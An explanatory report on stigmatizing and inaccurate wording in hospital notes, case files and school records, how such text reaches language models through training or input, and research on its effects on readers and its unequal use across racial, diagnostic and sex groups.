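# Stigmatizing language in institutional records as training data for AI models

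## Institutional records and how models learn from them

Hospitals, social services and schools keep records about the people they serve. Most of this text is routine, but some of it doubts, blames or demeans the person, and some of it is wrong. Developers train language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) on such records. Staff also use these models to summarize records and, increasingly, to draft new entries. A clinician's description of a person can therefore affect what a model writes about that person, and perhaps about other people.

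An invented hospital note shows the problem. Here is one wording:

> 52-year-old woman, wheelchair-bound with MS. Claims back pain is 9/10 and insists ibuprofen "does nothing". Noncompliant with physiotherapy, missed two of last four sessions. Refuses to go back until we treat the pain.

And here is another:

> 52-year-old woman with MS, uses a wheelchair. Reports back pain of 9/10, no relief from ibuprofen. Attended two of last four physiotherapy sessions. Would like us to treat the pain before she goes back.

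Both notes give the same age, diagnosis, pain score, drug and attendance. In the first, "claims" and the quotation marks suggest that she exaggerates, and "noncompliant" blames her for missing two sessions. This is stigmatizing language, meaning wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans a person beyond what the recorded facts require. Inaccuracy is a separate defect. If the clinic's attendance list was wrong and she went to all four sessions, both notes contain a false statement.

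### Who writes records, and for whom

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other health worker adds to a patient's record. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* points out that notes contain medical information missing from the parts of the record stored as codes and numbers. A hospital stay produces many kinds of notes, including an emergency or admission note, daily progress notes, specialists' consultations, nurses' plans of care, and a discharge summary. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) describes progress notes as a place for daily impressions and informal shorthand, while discharge summaries may follow a more structured format.

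Clinicians write notes mainly for one another, but also for payers. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an ethnographic study, quotes a senior surgeon as saying, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements." Another described building note templates around financial and legal rules that seemed arbitrary. Many patients can now read their notes too. A colleague on the same ward knows the author and can ask what "noncompliant" meant, while a model has only the text.

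Social workers' case files contain accounts of visits and phone calls, assessments, and reports for courts or other agencies that may decide where a child lives or what support a disabled adult gets. Teachers write school reports, as do psychologists and other specialists when a pupil may need special support. Parents and the pupil's next school read them. Both kinds of record can follow a person for years. But researchers have had much easier access to hospital text, so the evidence on copying and on model training comes almost entirely from clinical notes.

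### How copying keeps an old description alive

Record software lets clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's and edit it, a very common, time-saving practice that staff call copying forward. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in critical care, cites an audit in which 92.7% of progress notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) contained copied content. Of those notes, 58% contained documentation errors. Without an error rate for newly written notes, the 58% figure does not show that copying caused the errors.

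*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, a study of one intensive care unit, bears more directly on cause. Residents' notes there had grown to a median of 10,690 characters, about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day, compared with 1,922 characters for senior doctors' notes. Longer notes held a larger share of copied text. That share correlated weakly with errors of timing (a coefficient of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match), but not with false additions or omissions. So the specific problem copying seems to cause is that text stays in the notes after it is out of date.

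Copying text between notes can also keep a judgment in the record after the situation that prompted it has passed. Suppose a tired doctor types "noncompliant" on the first day of a stay. By the end of the week, the word may appear in five notes signed by three people and look like their independent opinions. Xavier and colleagues warn that a term, once entered, gets copied and reaches one care team after another. In the interviews for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, two residents raised this problem, which is thin evidence of how often it happens, and several patients objected to having their whole social history copied into notes where it wasn't relevant.

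Clinicians may be copying less text from old notes into new ones. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in emergency department notes drafted with an AI scribe, a tool that turns a recorded conversation into a note. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate.

### How a record reaches a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that the human author in fact wrote, and computes a penalty:

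penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the model gave "refuses" a probability of 0.05 and the author wrote "refuses", the penalty is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

The formula has no term for truth or fairness. If clinicians at a hospital write "noncompliant" more readily about one group of patients than another, a model can lower its penalty by learning that difference. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), who introduced a model trained on hospital notes in *Clinical Mamba*, caution that such models can inherit this kind of bias, for example by linking a medical condition to a demographic group. A sentence that appears in ten notes is counted ten times in the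 calculation unless someone removes the duplicates first.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, usually on web text, but it can also include records. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models built from scratch at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The team used 627 billion tokens of web text and 80 billion tokens from the system's own records, which comprised about 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023. The notes make up only about a ninth of that collection, but the team sampled equally from the two sources, so about half of Lang1's training text came from the hospital system. The web text had already been stripped of duplicates. For the notes, the paper lists cleaning steps that deal with punctuation, malformed characters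 and entries of fewer than ten words, none of which would remove copied sentences or change demeaning ones.

Continued pretraining repeats the same exercise on an existing model, using text from one field. It costs far less than training a new model from scratch, and it lets a hospital build on a general model. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on 282 billion tokens of biomedical text, including 166 billion tokens of clinical text from University of Florida Health. After several more steps, they had GatorOnco, a model that writes treatment plans. In a blind comparison on 79 patients, oncologists rated its plans about as correct and as safe as those of their colleagues.

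One of those further steps was fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on examples of a particular task, each paired with the desired answer. For GatorOnco, the examples included 316 real patient cases that oncologists had annotated with the treatment given and the reasons for it. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 on discharge notes, each paired with whether the patient came back within thirty days, and on admission notes, each paired with whether the insurer at first refused to pay. They found this step indispensable, because on predictions like these Lang1 performed close to chance throughout pretraining, however many notes it had processed.

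Stigmatizing language can therefore affect a model somewhat differently in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A model learns how clinicians talk about patients during pretraining, and fine-tuning can teach it to associate a word with an outcome. If patients whose notes contain "noncompliant" return to hospital more often, for whatever reason, the word helps predict readmission, and the model will apply it to the next patient whose doctor chose that word. The answers used in fine-tuning can also carry institutional judgments, since an insurer's refusal is an organisation's decision about a person.

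A record can also reach a model without training, when someone supplies it as input and asks for a summary or a recommendation. The text then affects only the answer to that request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that more than 300 health organisations already use AI summaries of patient records from Epic, a company whose software holds 43.7% of the market for acute-care health records. A model that has never trained on clinical notes can still be influenced by a note in its input, and cleaning the training data would not prevent this.

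Text that users send to a model sometimes becomes training data. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that in 2022 OpenAI stored everything users sent to its models for use in later training. Researchers who sent it notes from MIMIC, the collection that most of this field depends on, would have violated the terms of their access to those notes. By January 2023 they could use the same models through a Microsoft service certified for health data.

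### MIMIC and why research depends on it

MIMIC is a family of de-identified record collections from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, describe the free text in its newest version, which consists of 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. They used hand-written rules and a neural network to find names and other identifying details, and replaced each one with three underscores. This procedure does not remove opinions, so words such as "claims", "insists" and "refuses" remain in the notes.

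Researchers can download the MIMIC notes after they complete a course on handling human data and sign a use agreement. Almost no other hospital text is available this way, because de-identification is costly and difficult, and mistakes expose patients' identities. Jiang and colleagues write that, because of privacy concerns, the vast majority of clinical language models are trained on just two public sources, MIMIC and PubMed. PubMed is a database of research literature and contains no patient files. Citations of PhysioNet, the platform that hosts MIMIC and hundreds of other databases, give some sense of this reliance. More than 15,000 scientific publications cited PhysioNet in a single year, according to MIT's health sciences programme, HST.

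This dependence limits the study of stigmatizing language in particular. The older generation, MIMIC-III, contains many kinds of notes, and Yang and colleagues used about 2.08 million of them, from 46,520 patients, to continue pretraining their model. But those notes come only from intensive care, where many patients are too ill to disagree with staff. MIMIC-IV also includes patients outside intensive care and covers about 365,000 people in total, according to *M3*. However, Yang and colleagues did not use it because its free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports. It lacks the daily progress notes, where clinicians are perhaps most likely to express passing irritation. Every generation of MIMIC also reflects the writing habits of one American teaching hospital, in English. Findings from MIMIC may well hold elsewhere, but they need to be tested on other records.

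### Which current models contain record text

Lang1 and GatorOnco are unusual because their makers disclose how much hospital text the models were trained on. Both are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each comes from a single health system.

Vendors of record software have far more data, but their models do not necessarily learn from written notes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Epic first called Comet and now calls Curiosity. The team trained it on 115 billion coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, from 118 million patients. It predicts the next event in a patient's history much as a language model predicts the next word. It takes in no free text, so the wording of a note cannot affect it directly. An inaccurate description can still affect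 it if it is recorded as a wrong diagnosis code, and Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that documentation errors affect the model. Some judgments about patients also have codes, such as the one for noncompliance with treatment in the American code set for diagnoses. The team would like to add clinical notes and other data. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that Epic plans to release Curiosity as part of its record software in March 2027.

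Much less is public about the general models that most people use, because their makers seldom disclose whether institutional records are in the training data. In their table of the models they compared with Lang1, Jiang and colleagues list the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 3.2, some 9 trillion tokens, as an "unnamed public mix". That mix could include clinical notes or case files that have leaked onto the web, court documents that quote them, or published case reports, and the label gives no way to estimate how much of each. Researchers therefore mostly have to study general models by testing their output.

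## What counts as stigmatizing or inaccurate description

Researchers who want to find stigmatizing language in notes, or test how a model reacts to it, first have to decide which sentences qualify, and they have not settled on one definition. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies and found that definitions varied, though most studies concentrated on words that convey judgment in a particular discipline. The review itself starts from a broader definition, which covers language whose unintended meanings can perpetuate power dynamics and result in bias. That definition is hard to apply to a single sentence because it depends on effects that a reader cannot see in the text.

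A narrower definition is easier to check. It covers only wording that goes beyond what the recorded facts require. This limit matters in clinical notes. *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023) points out that most abusive language is better left unsaid, but clinicians have to document what they find. Often that includes something that carries stigma, such as a substance use disorder. "Drinks a bottle of vodka a day" belongs in the note even though it may be painful for the patient to read, while "hopeless drunk" adds only contempt. The author's intent does not matter under this definition. "Noncompliant" still blames the patient when a doctor writes it from habit, with no ill will.

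### Doubt, blame and maligning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, a study of how language models react to such wording, distinguish three types. Doubt is language that implies disbelief in the patient's symptoms or history. Blame puts missed treatment or a bad outcome down to personal failings and leaves out obstacles to care. Maligning covers derogatory terms, negative stereotypes and judgmental remarks about someone's behavior, emotions or social background. Clinical experts on the team wrote stigmatizing and neutral versions of the same sentences. Here are four of them, with some of the wording shortened or paraphrased:

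| Type | Stigmatizing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Is insisting that his pain is "still a 10" | Still has 10/10 pain |
| Blame | Noncompliant with his diuretics because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy | Unable to take his diuretics consistently, as he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
| Maligning | Narcotic dependent and in our emergency department frequently | Has 8–10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them in the emergency department |
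| Maligning | Has decided, after a Google search, that he has fibromyalgia | Has read about fibromyalgia and believes he may have it |

The first pair changes only the wording, but the third also changes the facts, because the neutral version adds how often the man comes and why. Another of the team's pairs contrasts "poor effort" in a movement test with movement limited by discomfort. These phrases explain the same observation differently, and an examiner who knows only that the patient stopped moving cannot honestly write either.

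Harrigian and colleagues used real notes from Johns Hopkins hospitals and MIMIC, and their classes only partly match these types. Their group for credibility and obstinacy includes one class for disbelief ("claims to see a therapist") and another for patients or families whom the note's writer presents as inflexible ("insists on being admitted"). Huang and colleagues treat "insists" as a marker of doubt. In real notes, the word can suggest either that a woman exaggerates or that she will not listen, and only the rest of the sentence shows which.

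The compliance group is similar to blame but broader. Its negative class includes any statement that a patient is not, or may not be, following medical advice, even "mother declines vaccines", which reports a decision without blaming anyone. The third group, descriptors, comes closest to maligning, with examples such as "drug-seeking behavior". But it also includes "poor historian" and "concern for secondary gain" (a suspicion that the patient wants something other than treatment), which attack the patient's credibility. Counts of "doubt" under the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

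Some of the judgments are also difficult. One clinician and two research assistants labeled the sentences for Harrigian and colleagues. They agreed often, but least often about credibility and obstinacy, where the labels required more personal interpretation. The team labeled "not combative or belligerent" neutral but noted that such phrases suggest someone expected trouble.

### Testimonial injustice

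In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) used the title term for cases in which a speaker gets less credibility than they deserve because of the hearer's prejudice. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* gives the example of a doctor who believes that black people have higher pain thresholds and so discounts what a black patient reports about pain. The same paper relays an argument that disabled people are often victims too, because of a prejudice that they are tragic and pitiable. Someone who holds that view may not believe a disabled woman who says her life is going well.

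*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* applies the idea to medical records. The same researchers had earlier looked for three signs of doubt in notes: phrasing that reports the patient's history as hearsay, quotation marks around the patient's words, and specific words that express doubt.

These signs are evidence of testimonial injustice but do not prove it, because testimonial injustice is something a hearer does out of prejudice. A doctor may write "claims" because a test result contradicts the patient, or because a senior colleague always wrote it. Testimonial injustice can also leave no trace in the wording. *Medical misogyny*, which applies Fricker's account to women's healthcare in the UK, describes how it can operate in advance, when a hearer never asks for someone's view because they assume it would not be credible. If a doctor never asks a woman about her pain,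 the note about her contains no "claims" or quotation marks. A single sentence can therefore seldom establish testimonial injustice. A difference between groups is better evidence, provided the patients were otherwise in similar situations.

### Demeaning, false, both or neither

The woman with multiple sclerosis (MS) in the invented note can illustrate all four cases.

Suppose a doctor writes "drug-seeking, gets opioids from three other clinics" in a patient's chart, but pharmacy records show no other prescriptions. The note is demeaning and false. Deleting "drug-seeking" would make it more polite but leave the false claim about the clinics.

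The note "Frequent flyer, fifth visit this month" is demeaning but may be true. The next doctor needs the number of visits but not the nickname, which anyone can remove without checking other information.

A woman who uses a wheelchair may be described in her record as "walks independently," perhaps because a template filled in the phrase. The phrase is neutral in tone but may be false. A search for harsh words would miss it, yet it could do her more harm than an insulting nickname if an insurer relied on it to refuse her a new wheelchair.

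It is often hard to tell whether a neutrally worded sentence is false. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* mentions a patient whose suicide attempt was recharacterized as "impulsive", although she did not agree. The word sounds clinical, and the paper warns that such changes are likely to go uncontested and to influence how other practitioners understand the patient. No test can verify her state of mind. An accurate record would include both her account and the clinician's impression, and make clear which is which.

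An accurate note such as "alcohol use disorder, last drink yesterday evening" may be unwelcome, but it is not demeaning. A hospital doctor needs this information because sudden withdrawal from alcohol can cause seizures.

Patients' reactions do not reliably distinguish stigmatizing descriptions from inaccurate ones. In one survey of 22,959 patients, included in the review by Barcelona and colleagues, 2,411 (about a tenth) had felt judged or offended by something in their notes. Their reasons included errors and surprises as well as labels and disrespect.

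The distinction between facts and wording also determines what an experiment can show. If readers choose a weaker painkiller after an experimenter changes "reports" to "claims", the wording caused the change, because the patient and the facts stayed the same. If readers change the plan after someone corrects "walks independently" to "uses a wheelchair", they are responding to new information, as they should.

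### A substitution test

One way to apply the definition is to list the facts behind a sentence, rewrite it using only those facts, and compare the two versions. The original was stigmatizing if the rewrite lost only an attitude, but if the rewrite lost a fact, it needs correcting. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students about documentation, proposes a similar exercise in which students compare a patient "with 10/10 pain" to one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first presents the pain as a fact, while the second presents it as a subjective and even suspicious account.

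The test works fairly well on "refused". Changing "he refuses his oxygen mask" to "he is not tolerating the oxygen mask" replaces a decision with a physical difficulty. The new wording is more accurate if he took the mask off because it hurt. If he understood the risks and said no, "declined the oxygen mask after we explained the risks" keeps the decision and removes only the suggestion of stubbornness.

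Clinicians conventionally write "denies chest pain" to mean that they asked and the patient answered no. "Reports no chest pain" contains the same information, and it may spare a patient who reads the note the impression that someone doubted the answer. But to a reader who knows the convention, "denies" conveys hardly any attitude. Counting every "denies" as stigmatizing would mix thousands of routine answers with real expressions of disbelief. "Denies drinking, smells strongly of alcohol" does express doubt, but the doubt comes from the smell, so changing the first part to "reports no drinking" would not remove it.

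"Noncompliant" is harder, because it often replaces facts that the author left out. The invented note also gave an attendance figure, so deleting the word lost nothing. On its own, "noncompliant with medication" leaves out which drug the patient missed, how many doses, and whether the reason was cost, side effects, forgetfulness or choice. The author could supply these details, but anyone else, including a program that rewrites old notes, would have to invent them. Changing the word to "nonadherent" makes it milder without adding the missing details.

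In medical usage, a "poor historian" is a patient who gives an unclear account of their illness. Medical Economics' *Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes* reports that suggested replacements include "patient unable to provide a complete history". That is better, but it still attributes the problem to the patient, which may be wrong. If a deaf woman's history is incomplete and the hospital provided no sign language interpreter, an accurate description includes both facts. A man whose speech is slow after a stroke might have been able to give a full history in twenty minutes but was given only five. For disabled patients in particular, the test for stigmatizing or inaccurate description should include facts about the conversation as well as the person.

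Whether quotation marks are appropriate depends on whether the exact words matter. Barcelona and colleagues cite a note in which the patient "states that the wound 'busted open'" as an example of quotation that highlights unsophisticated speech. "The wound reopened" gives a surgeon the same information. But a patient's own description of chest pain can help with diagnosis, and in a psychiatric note the exact words of a threat or a suicidal statement may be essential. Quotation marks around a single ordinary word, like "trouble" in the pharmacy example, usually just signal disbelief.

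The test does not give a single answer for some disability terms. "Wheelchair-bound" is fairly easy to judge, because "uses a wheelchair" states the same fact without suggesting confinement. But "person with autism" (person-first language) and "autistic person" (identity-first language) also state the same fact, and disabled people disagree about which is respectful. Some want the person named before the condition. Others regard the condition as part of who they are, and find that the person-first form treats it as something shameful that should be kept separate from them.

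Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025) argue in *From Context to Care* that there is no single correct form of destigmatized language, because people within one group can have conflicting preferences about their shared identity. Similarly, patients in the drug-use study *There's a lot of people who love them* strongly preferred respectful language from clinicians but still wanted to be able to call themselves an "addict". Someone editing a million old notes can't ask each patient which term they prefer, as a clinician can. A rule that converts every identity-first phrase to person-first would impose one side of the disagreement on everyone.

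The test also works less well when the problem is the choice of facts. In an example from Haldar and colleagues, a patient mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies, and the clinician then records having advised her on the dangers of smoking. No word there is demeaning, and a rewrite with the same facts would read much the same. Yet one could argue, as they do, that the sentence stigmatizes her beliefs and a cultural practice by treating that use as a health problem. A reviewer would have to ask why the clinician put the two facts together, and may need to know more about the visit than the note contains.

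### When a clinician's doubt is information

One objection is that a doctor's doubt can be useful. Patients are sometimes mistaken, and a few lie. If an experienced doctor finds an account implausible, the next doctor should know, and a record that left this out would be less accurate. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* criticises how clinicians discount patients, but accepts that clinicians need reliable generalisations about how illnesses present to diagnose them.

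The author of a record can state a doubt openly and give the grounds for it. *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* gives an example from a simulated handoff, the spoken briefing that one clinician gives another at the end of a shift. In one version, a doctor mocks a man who reports pain of ten out of ten from his bunions. In the researchers' neutral version, the doctor says, "I don't expect bunions to be that painful, and it doesn't look like gout." This keeps the doubt but presents it as the doctor's own opinion, with a reason that a colleague can check. The phrase "claims 10/10 pain" would imply doubt without giving the reason or showing whose doubt it was.

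But the neutral version left out a relevant observation. In the original, the doctor also mentions that tapping the bunion doesn't hurt the man when he is looking away. By the substitution test, the rewrite should have kept this, perhaps as "not tender when tapped while distracted". Another neutral version in the same study left out even more. A doctor had questioned whether a boy's chest tightness was a severe allergic reaction, partly because the boy was anxious in general, but the rewrite just asks the colleague to assess for one. Rewriters trying to remove an attitude can easily remove the doctor's reasoning too.

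*Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*, a study of injured patients' records, lists as an example of questioning credibility a note that a man "states he cannot lift his right arm", although staff had seen him raise both arms several times that day. This sentence is not obviously stigmatizing, because a therapist needs to know both what the man said and what staff saw, and strength or pain may vary over a day. It would become stigmatizing if the writer used "claims" instead of "states", or concluded from the observation alone that the man was faking.

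A clinician may sense that something is wrong before being able to say why, and requiring a reason could suppress a useful hunch. The clinician can still write that the account does not seem to fit and that the reason is unclear. Prejudice can feel just like a hunch to the person who has it, so it helps if later readers can tell that the note records only an impression. This takes longer to write than "claims", which matters on a busy ward.

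### Experiments on human readers

The notes that *Beyond Words* recommends for teaching come from an experiment published in 2018. The participants, 413 medical students and residents at one American teaching hospital, read about a fictional 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a stigmatizing or a neutral note. Both notes contained the same medical information, and the stigmatizing phrases came from real records.

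Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the man, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for the other readers. The residents, a little under half of the participants, also chose his pain treatment. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher means more intensive, those who read the stigmatizing note averaged 4.7 and the others 5.3. When the researchers asked participants after they had judged the man, many could point out the loaded phrases.

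This is good evidence that the way a note describes someone affects care decisions, at least hypothetical ones, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone. The two notes differed in about twenty places. Some of the differences were irrelevant added details, such as the man spending time with friends outside McDonald's and his girlfriend having her shoes on the bed, and at least one, the pair about the oxygen mask, changed a fact. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of these changes and the loaded words.

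*Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* describes an earlier experiment that varied a single term. Physicians read about either a "substance abuser" or someone "having a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" were more likely to hold the person responsible and to favor punitive measures.

Stigmatizing language can have a small effect on treatment choices. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, randomized 366 medical students from three Chicago-area schools to read a stigmatizing or neutral account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. The 191 who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment on two multiple-choice questions (p = 0.027; if the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time).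 But the wording accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in the students' choices. Students who had been taught more about addiction chose better treatment, and this accounted for about 3.3% of the variation, though the teaching was not randomly assigned. More teaching was not associated with better attitudes toward these patients.

In a small online experiment, 75 American trainees in rehabilitation medicine read about a man or woman with a spinal cord injury in one of two wordings. The stigmatizing version lowered their score for attitudes toward the patient by 4.8 points, much as in the sickle cell experiment, but made no significant difference to their attitudes toward disabled people in general.

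The handoff study tested memory as well as attitudes. Its 169 residents and senior medical students each listened to biased or neutral versions of up to three handoffs, adapted from real ones about Black patients, and then answered a question about a key clinical fact. Overall, 88% answered correctly after biased handoffs and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But after handoffs that blamed the patient or a parent, only 77% answered correctly, compared with 93% for the neutral versions. Handoffs that expressed doubt did not reduce accuracy. Only 23% of the people invited took part, and like most of these experiments, the study used trainees and simulated cases, so the size of the effect on experienced clinicians with real patients is uncertain. If the result for blame holds up, though, blaming language makes people more likely to miss the clinical information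 a handoff is meant to pass on, as well as worsening their opinion of the patient.

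## Who is described this way in clinical notes

Researchers have studied language that blames or doubts patients mostly by race, in American hospitals. Most have found more of it in the notes of Black patients than in those of White patients. Differences between women and men are small and inconsistent, and evidence on disabled people is limited. Some diagnoses, such as substance use disorders, are also strongly associated with this language, and one large study found a stronger association with diagnosis than with race.

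### Black patients

In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients of a Chicago medical center for fifteen words, including "noncompliant", "refuse" and "agitated". These were history and physical notes, which record why a patient came, their background and the treatment plan. Some uses were irrelevant (a "non-compliant balloon" is a medical device), so the team labeled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a program to identify the negative uses. About 11% of Black patients had at least one negative description, compared with 4% of White patients.

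The paper's main result, as in most of these studies, is an odds ratio. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, marital status, general health and several other factors, the odds of a negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Because negative descriptions are uncommon, Black patients were roughly two and a half times as likely to receive one.

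Other studies found smaller gaps. *Testimonial Injustice: Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women* (Beach, Saha and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of doubt in 9,251 notes from one outpatient practice. For Black patients, the odds that a note contained a judgment word such as "claims" or "insists" were 1.25 times as high, and the odds that it contained a quotation were 1.48 times as high.

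*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, a later study by some of the same researchers, analyzed 13.1 million notes on 1.5 million patients of a mid-Atlantic health system. This time the researchers counted only wording that explicitly questioned a patient's credibility, and trained their program to ignore sentences like "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". Fewer than 1% of notes contained such wording, but the odds were 1.29 times as high for Black patients. The gap was wider for "poor historian" and similar phrases about a patient's ability to give an account (odds ratio 1.50) than for words that imply dishonesty (1.16). Clinicians were also less likely to call Black patients good or reliable historians.

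The pattern did not hold for every word or every minority group. "Drug-seeking" and "narcotic-seeking" were less likely to appear in Black patients' notes, and the researchers suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the stereotype. Doubting language was less likely in notes on Asian patients than in notes on White patients (odds ratio 0.85), and about equally likely in notes on Hispanic and White patients.

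*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals and found what the researchers call doubt language in 71% of them. Their list includes "reports" and "denies", which each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims", which appeared in 0.3%. The odds of a note containing doubt language were 1.21 times as high for Black patients. Because most notes contain a listed word, this is a small difference, equivalent to a rise from 69% to 73%. It is also hard to interpret, because other researchers consider some of these words respectful. *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026) lists "reports", "endorses" and "states" among the preferred ways to convey a patient's point of view. But Lee's team found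 a similar gap (an odds ratio of 1.27) for "claims" and "believes" alone, which express doubt more clearly.

The largest exception is *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which searched 15 million notes on 851,130 adults in New York's public hospitals. It found stigmatizing terms in the records of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients, and adjustment did not reverse that order. One possible reason is that its nine search terms are mostly about conflict or temperament, such as "combative", "belligerent" and "unpleasant", and do not include "noncompliant", "refused" or "claims". Another is that the hospitals serve mainly people on low incomes, so their White patients may be poorer or sicker than White patients elsewhere. Still, a study of this size is a good reason not to assume that the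 gap found in Chicago exists in every health system.

### Diagnosis, housing and injury

In the New York study, stigmatizing language was more strongly associated with homelessness, drug or alcohol use disorders, and chronic illness than with race. About 16% of patients who had experienced homelessness had at least one stigmatizing term in their records, as did 15% of those with a drug or alcohol use disorder, compared with 3% of all patients. After adjustment, the odds of having such a term were 2.4 times as high for patients who had experienced homelessness, 3.1 times as high for those with a drug or alcohol use disorder, and 10.1 times as high for those with two or more chronic conditions. The last figure probably exaggerates the difference in how clinicians write about these patients, because sicker people have more notes and so more chances for a listed term to appear. Gogia and colleagues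 adjusted for outpatient and emergency visits but not for inpatient stays, whose notes had the highest rate of these terms.

In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) compared three diagnoses in 48,651 admission notes from a large Massachusetts hospital. They found stigmatizing language about the condition in 6.9% of notes on patients with diabetes, 3.4% of those on patients with substance use disorders and 0.7% of those on patients with chronic pain. Each condition had its own word list, so the higher rate for diabetes doesn't mean that clinicians stigmatize it most. The diabetes list includes everyday words such as "noncompliant" and "refused", while the chronic pain list includes rarer accusations such as "malingering" (faking illness).

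Stigmatizing language was more common in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients. The difference was 0.67 percentage points across all admissions, 2.1 for diabetes, 2.2 for substance use and 1.0 for chronic pain.

In notes about substance use, a single word can account for nearly all the stigmatizing language. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* examined 221 hospital encounters and found stigmatizing language in 29% of them. Of the 66 occurrences, 63 were "abuse" where the writer could have put "use". American diagnosis codes contain the phrase "opioid abuse", so some clinicians may have repeated the official label.

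The cause of an injury may also affect how a patient is described. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* found doubt and stereotyping more often in the records of people with violent injuries than in those of people hurt in car crashes. Crash patients' records also contained such language, including a note that a driver "claims being dizzy while driving".

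### Women

Women often report that clinicians dismiss their symptoms, so their notes may contain more doubt. Two of the studies that tested this measured something broader than stigmatizing language. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) counted emotion words in 1.85 million notes from MIMIC-III, the older of the Boston collections. *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients* (Kuipers, Overmars and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 1,036 Dutch clinic letters mentioned each of 25 features, such as headache or stress, for women and men. The table lists their results alongside those of two studies of stigmatizing language.

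| Study | What the researchers measured | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Beach, Saha and colleagues | Quotations | Odds 1.22 times as high |
| Beach, Saha and colleagues | Judgment words and hearsay phrasing | No difference |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Any stigmatizing term, all patients | No clear difference |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Terms about substance use, patients with that diagnosis | 1.1 percentage points lower |
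| Markowitz | Negative emotion words | 1.41% of words, against 1.39% |
| Kuipers and colleagues | 25 documented features | No difference after correction for multiple tests |

The quotation result is the clearest sign that clinicians doubt women more, but quotation marks do not always express doubt. Sun and colleagues also searched for "hysterical", a word long used against women, and hardly ever found it. Women made up 56% of the patients in their sample but 51% of those described negatively.

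Markowitz interprets the difference in emotion words as evidence of gender bias. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly one extra word in 5,000, and in a sample of nearly two million notes, even a trivial difference can be significant. The software also counted "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion, so a nurse who carefully recorded a woman's pain after surgery would have added to the apparent bias.

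One of the Dutch results suggests a different kind of disparity. Before correction, the letters about women mentioned headache more often, but they also stated more often that the patient had no headache. Clinicians may therefore have asked women about headaches more often, which a study that counts only loaded words would not detect.

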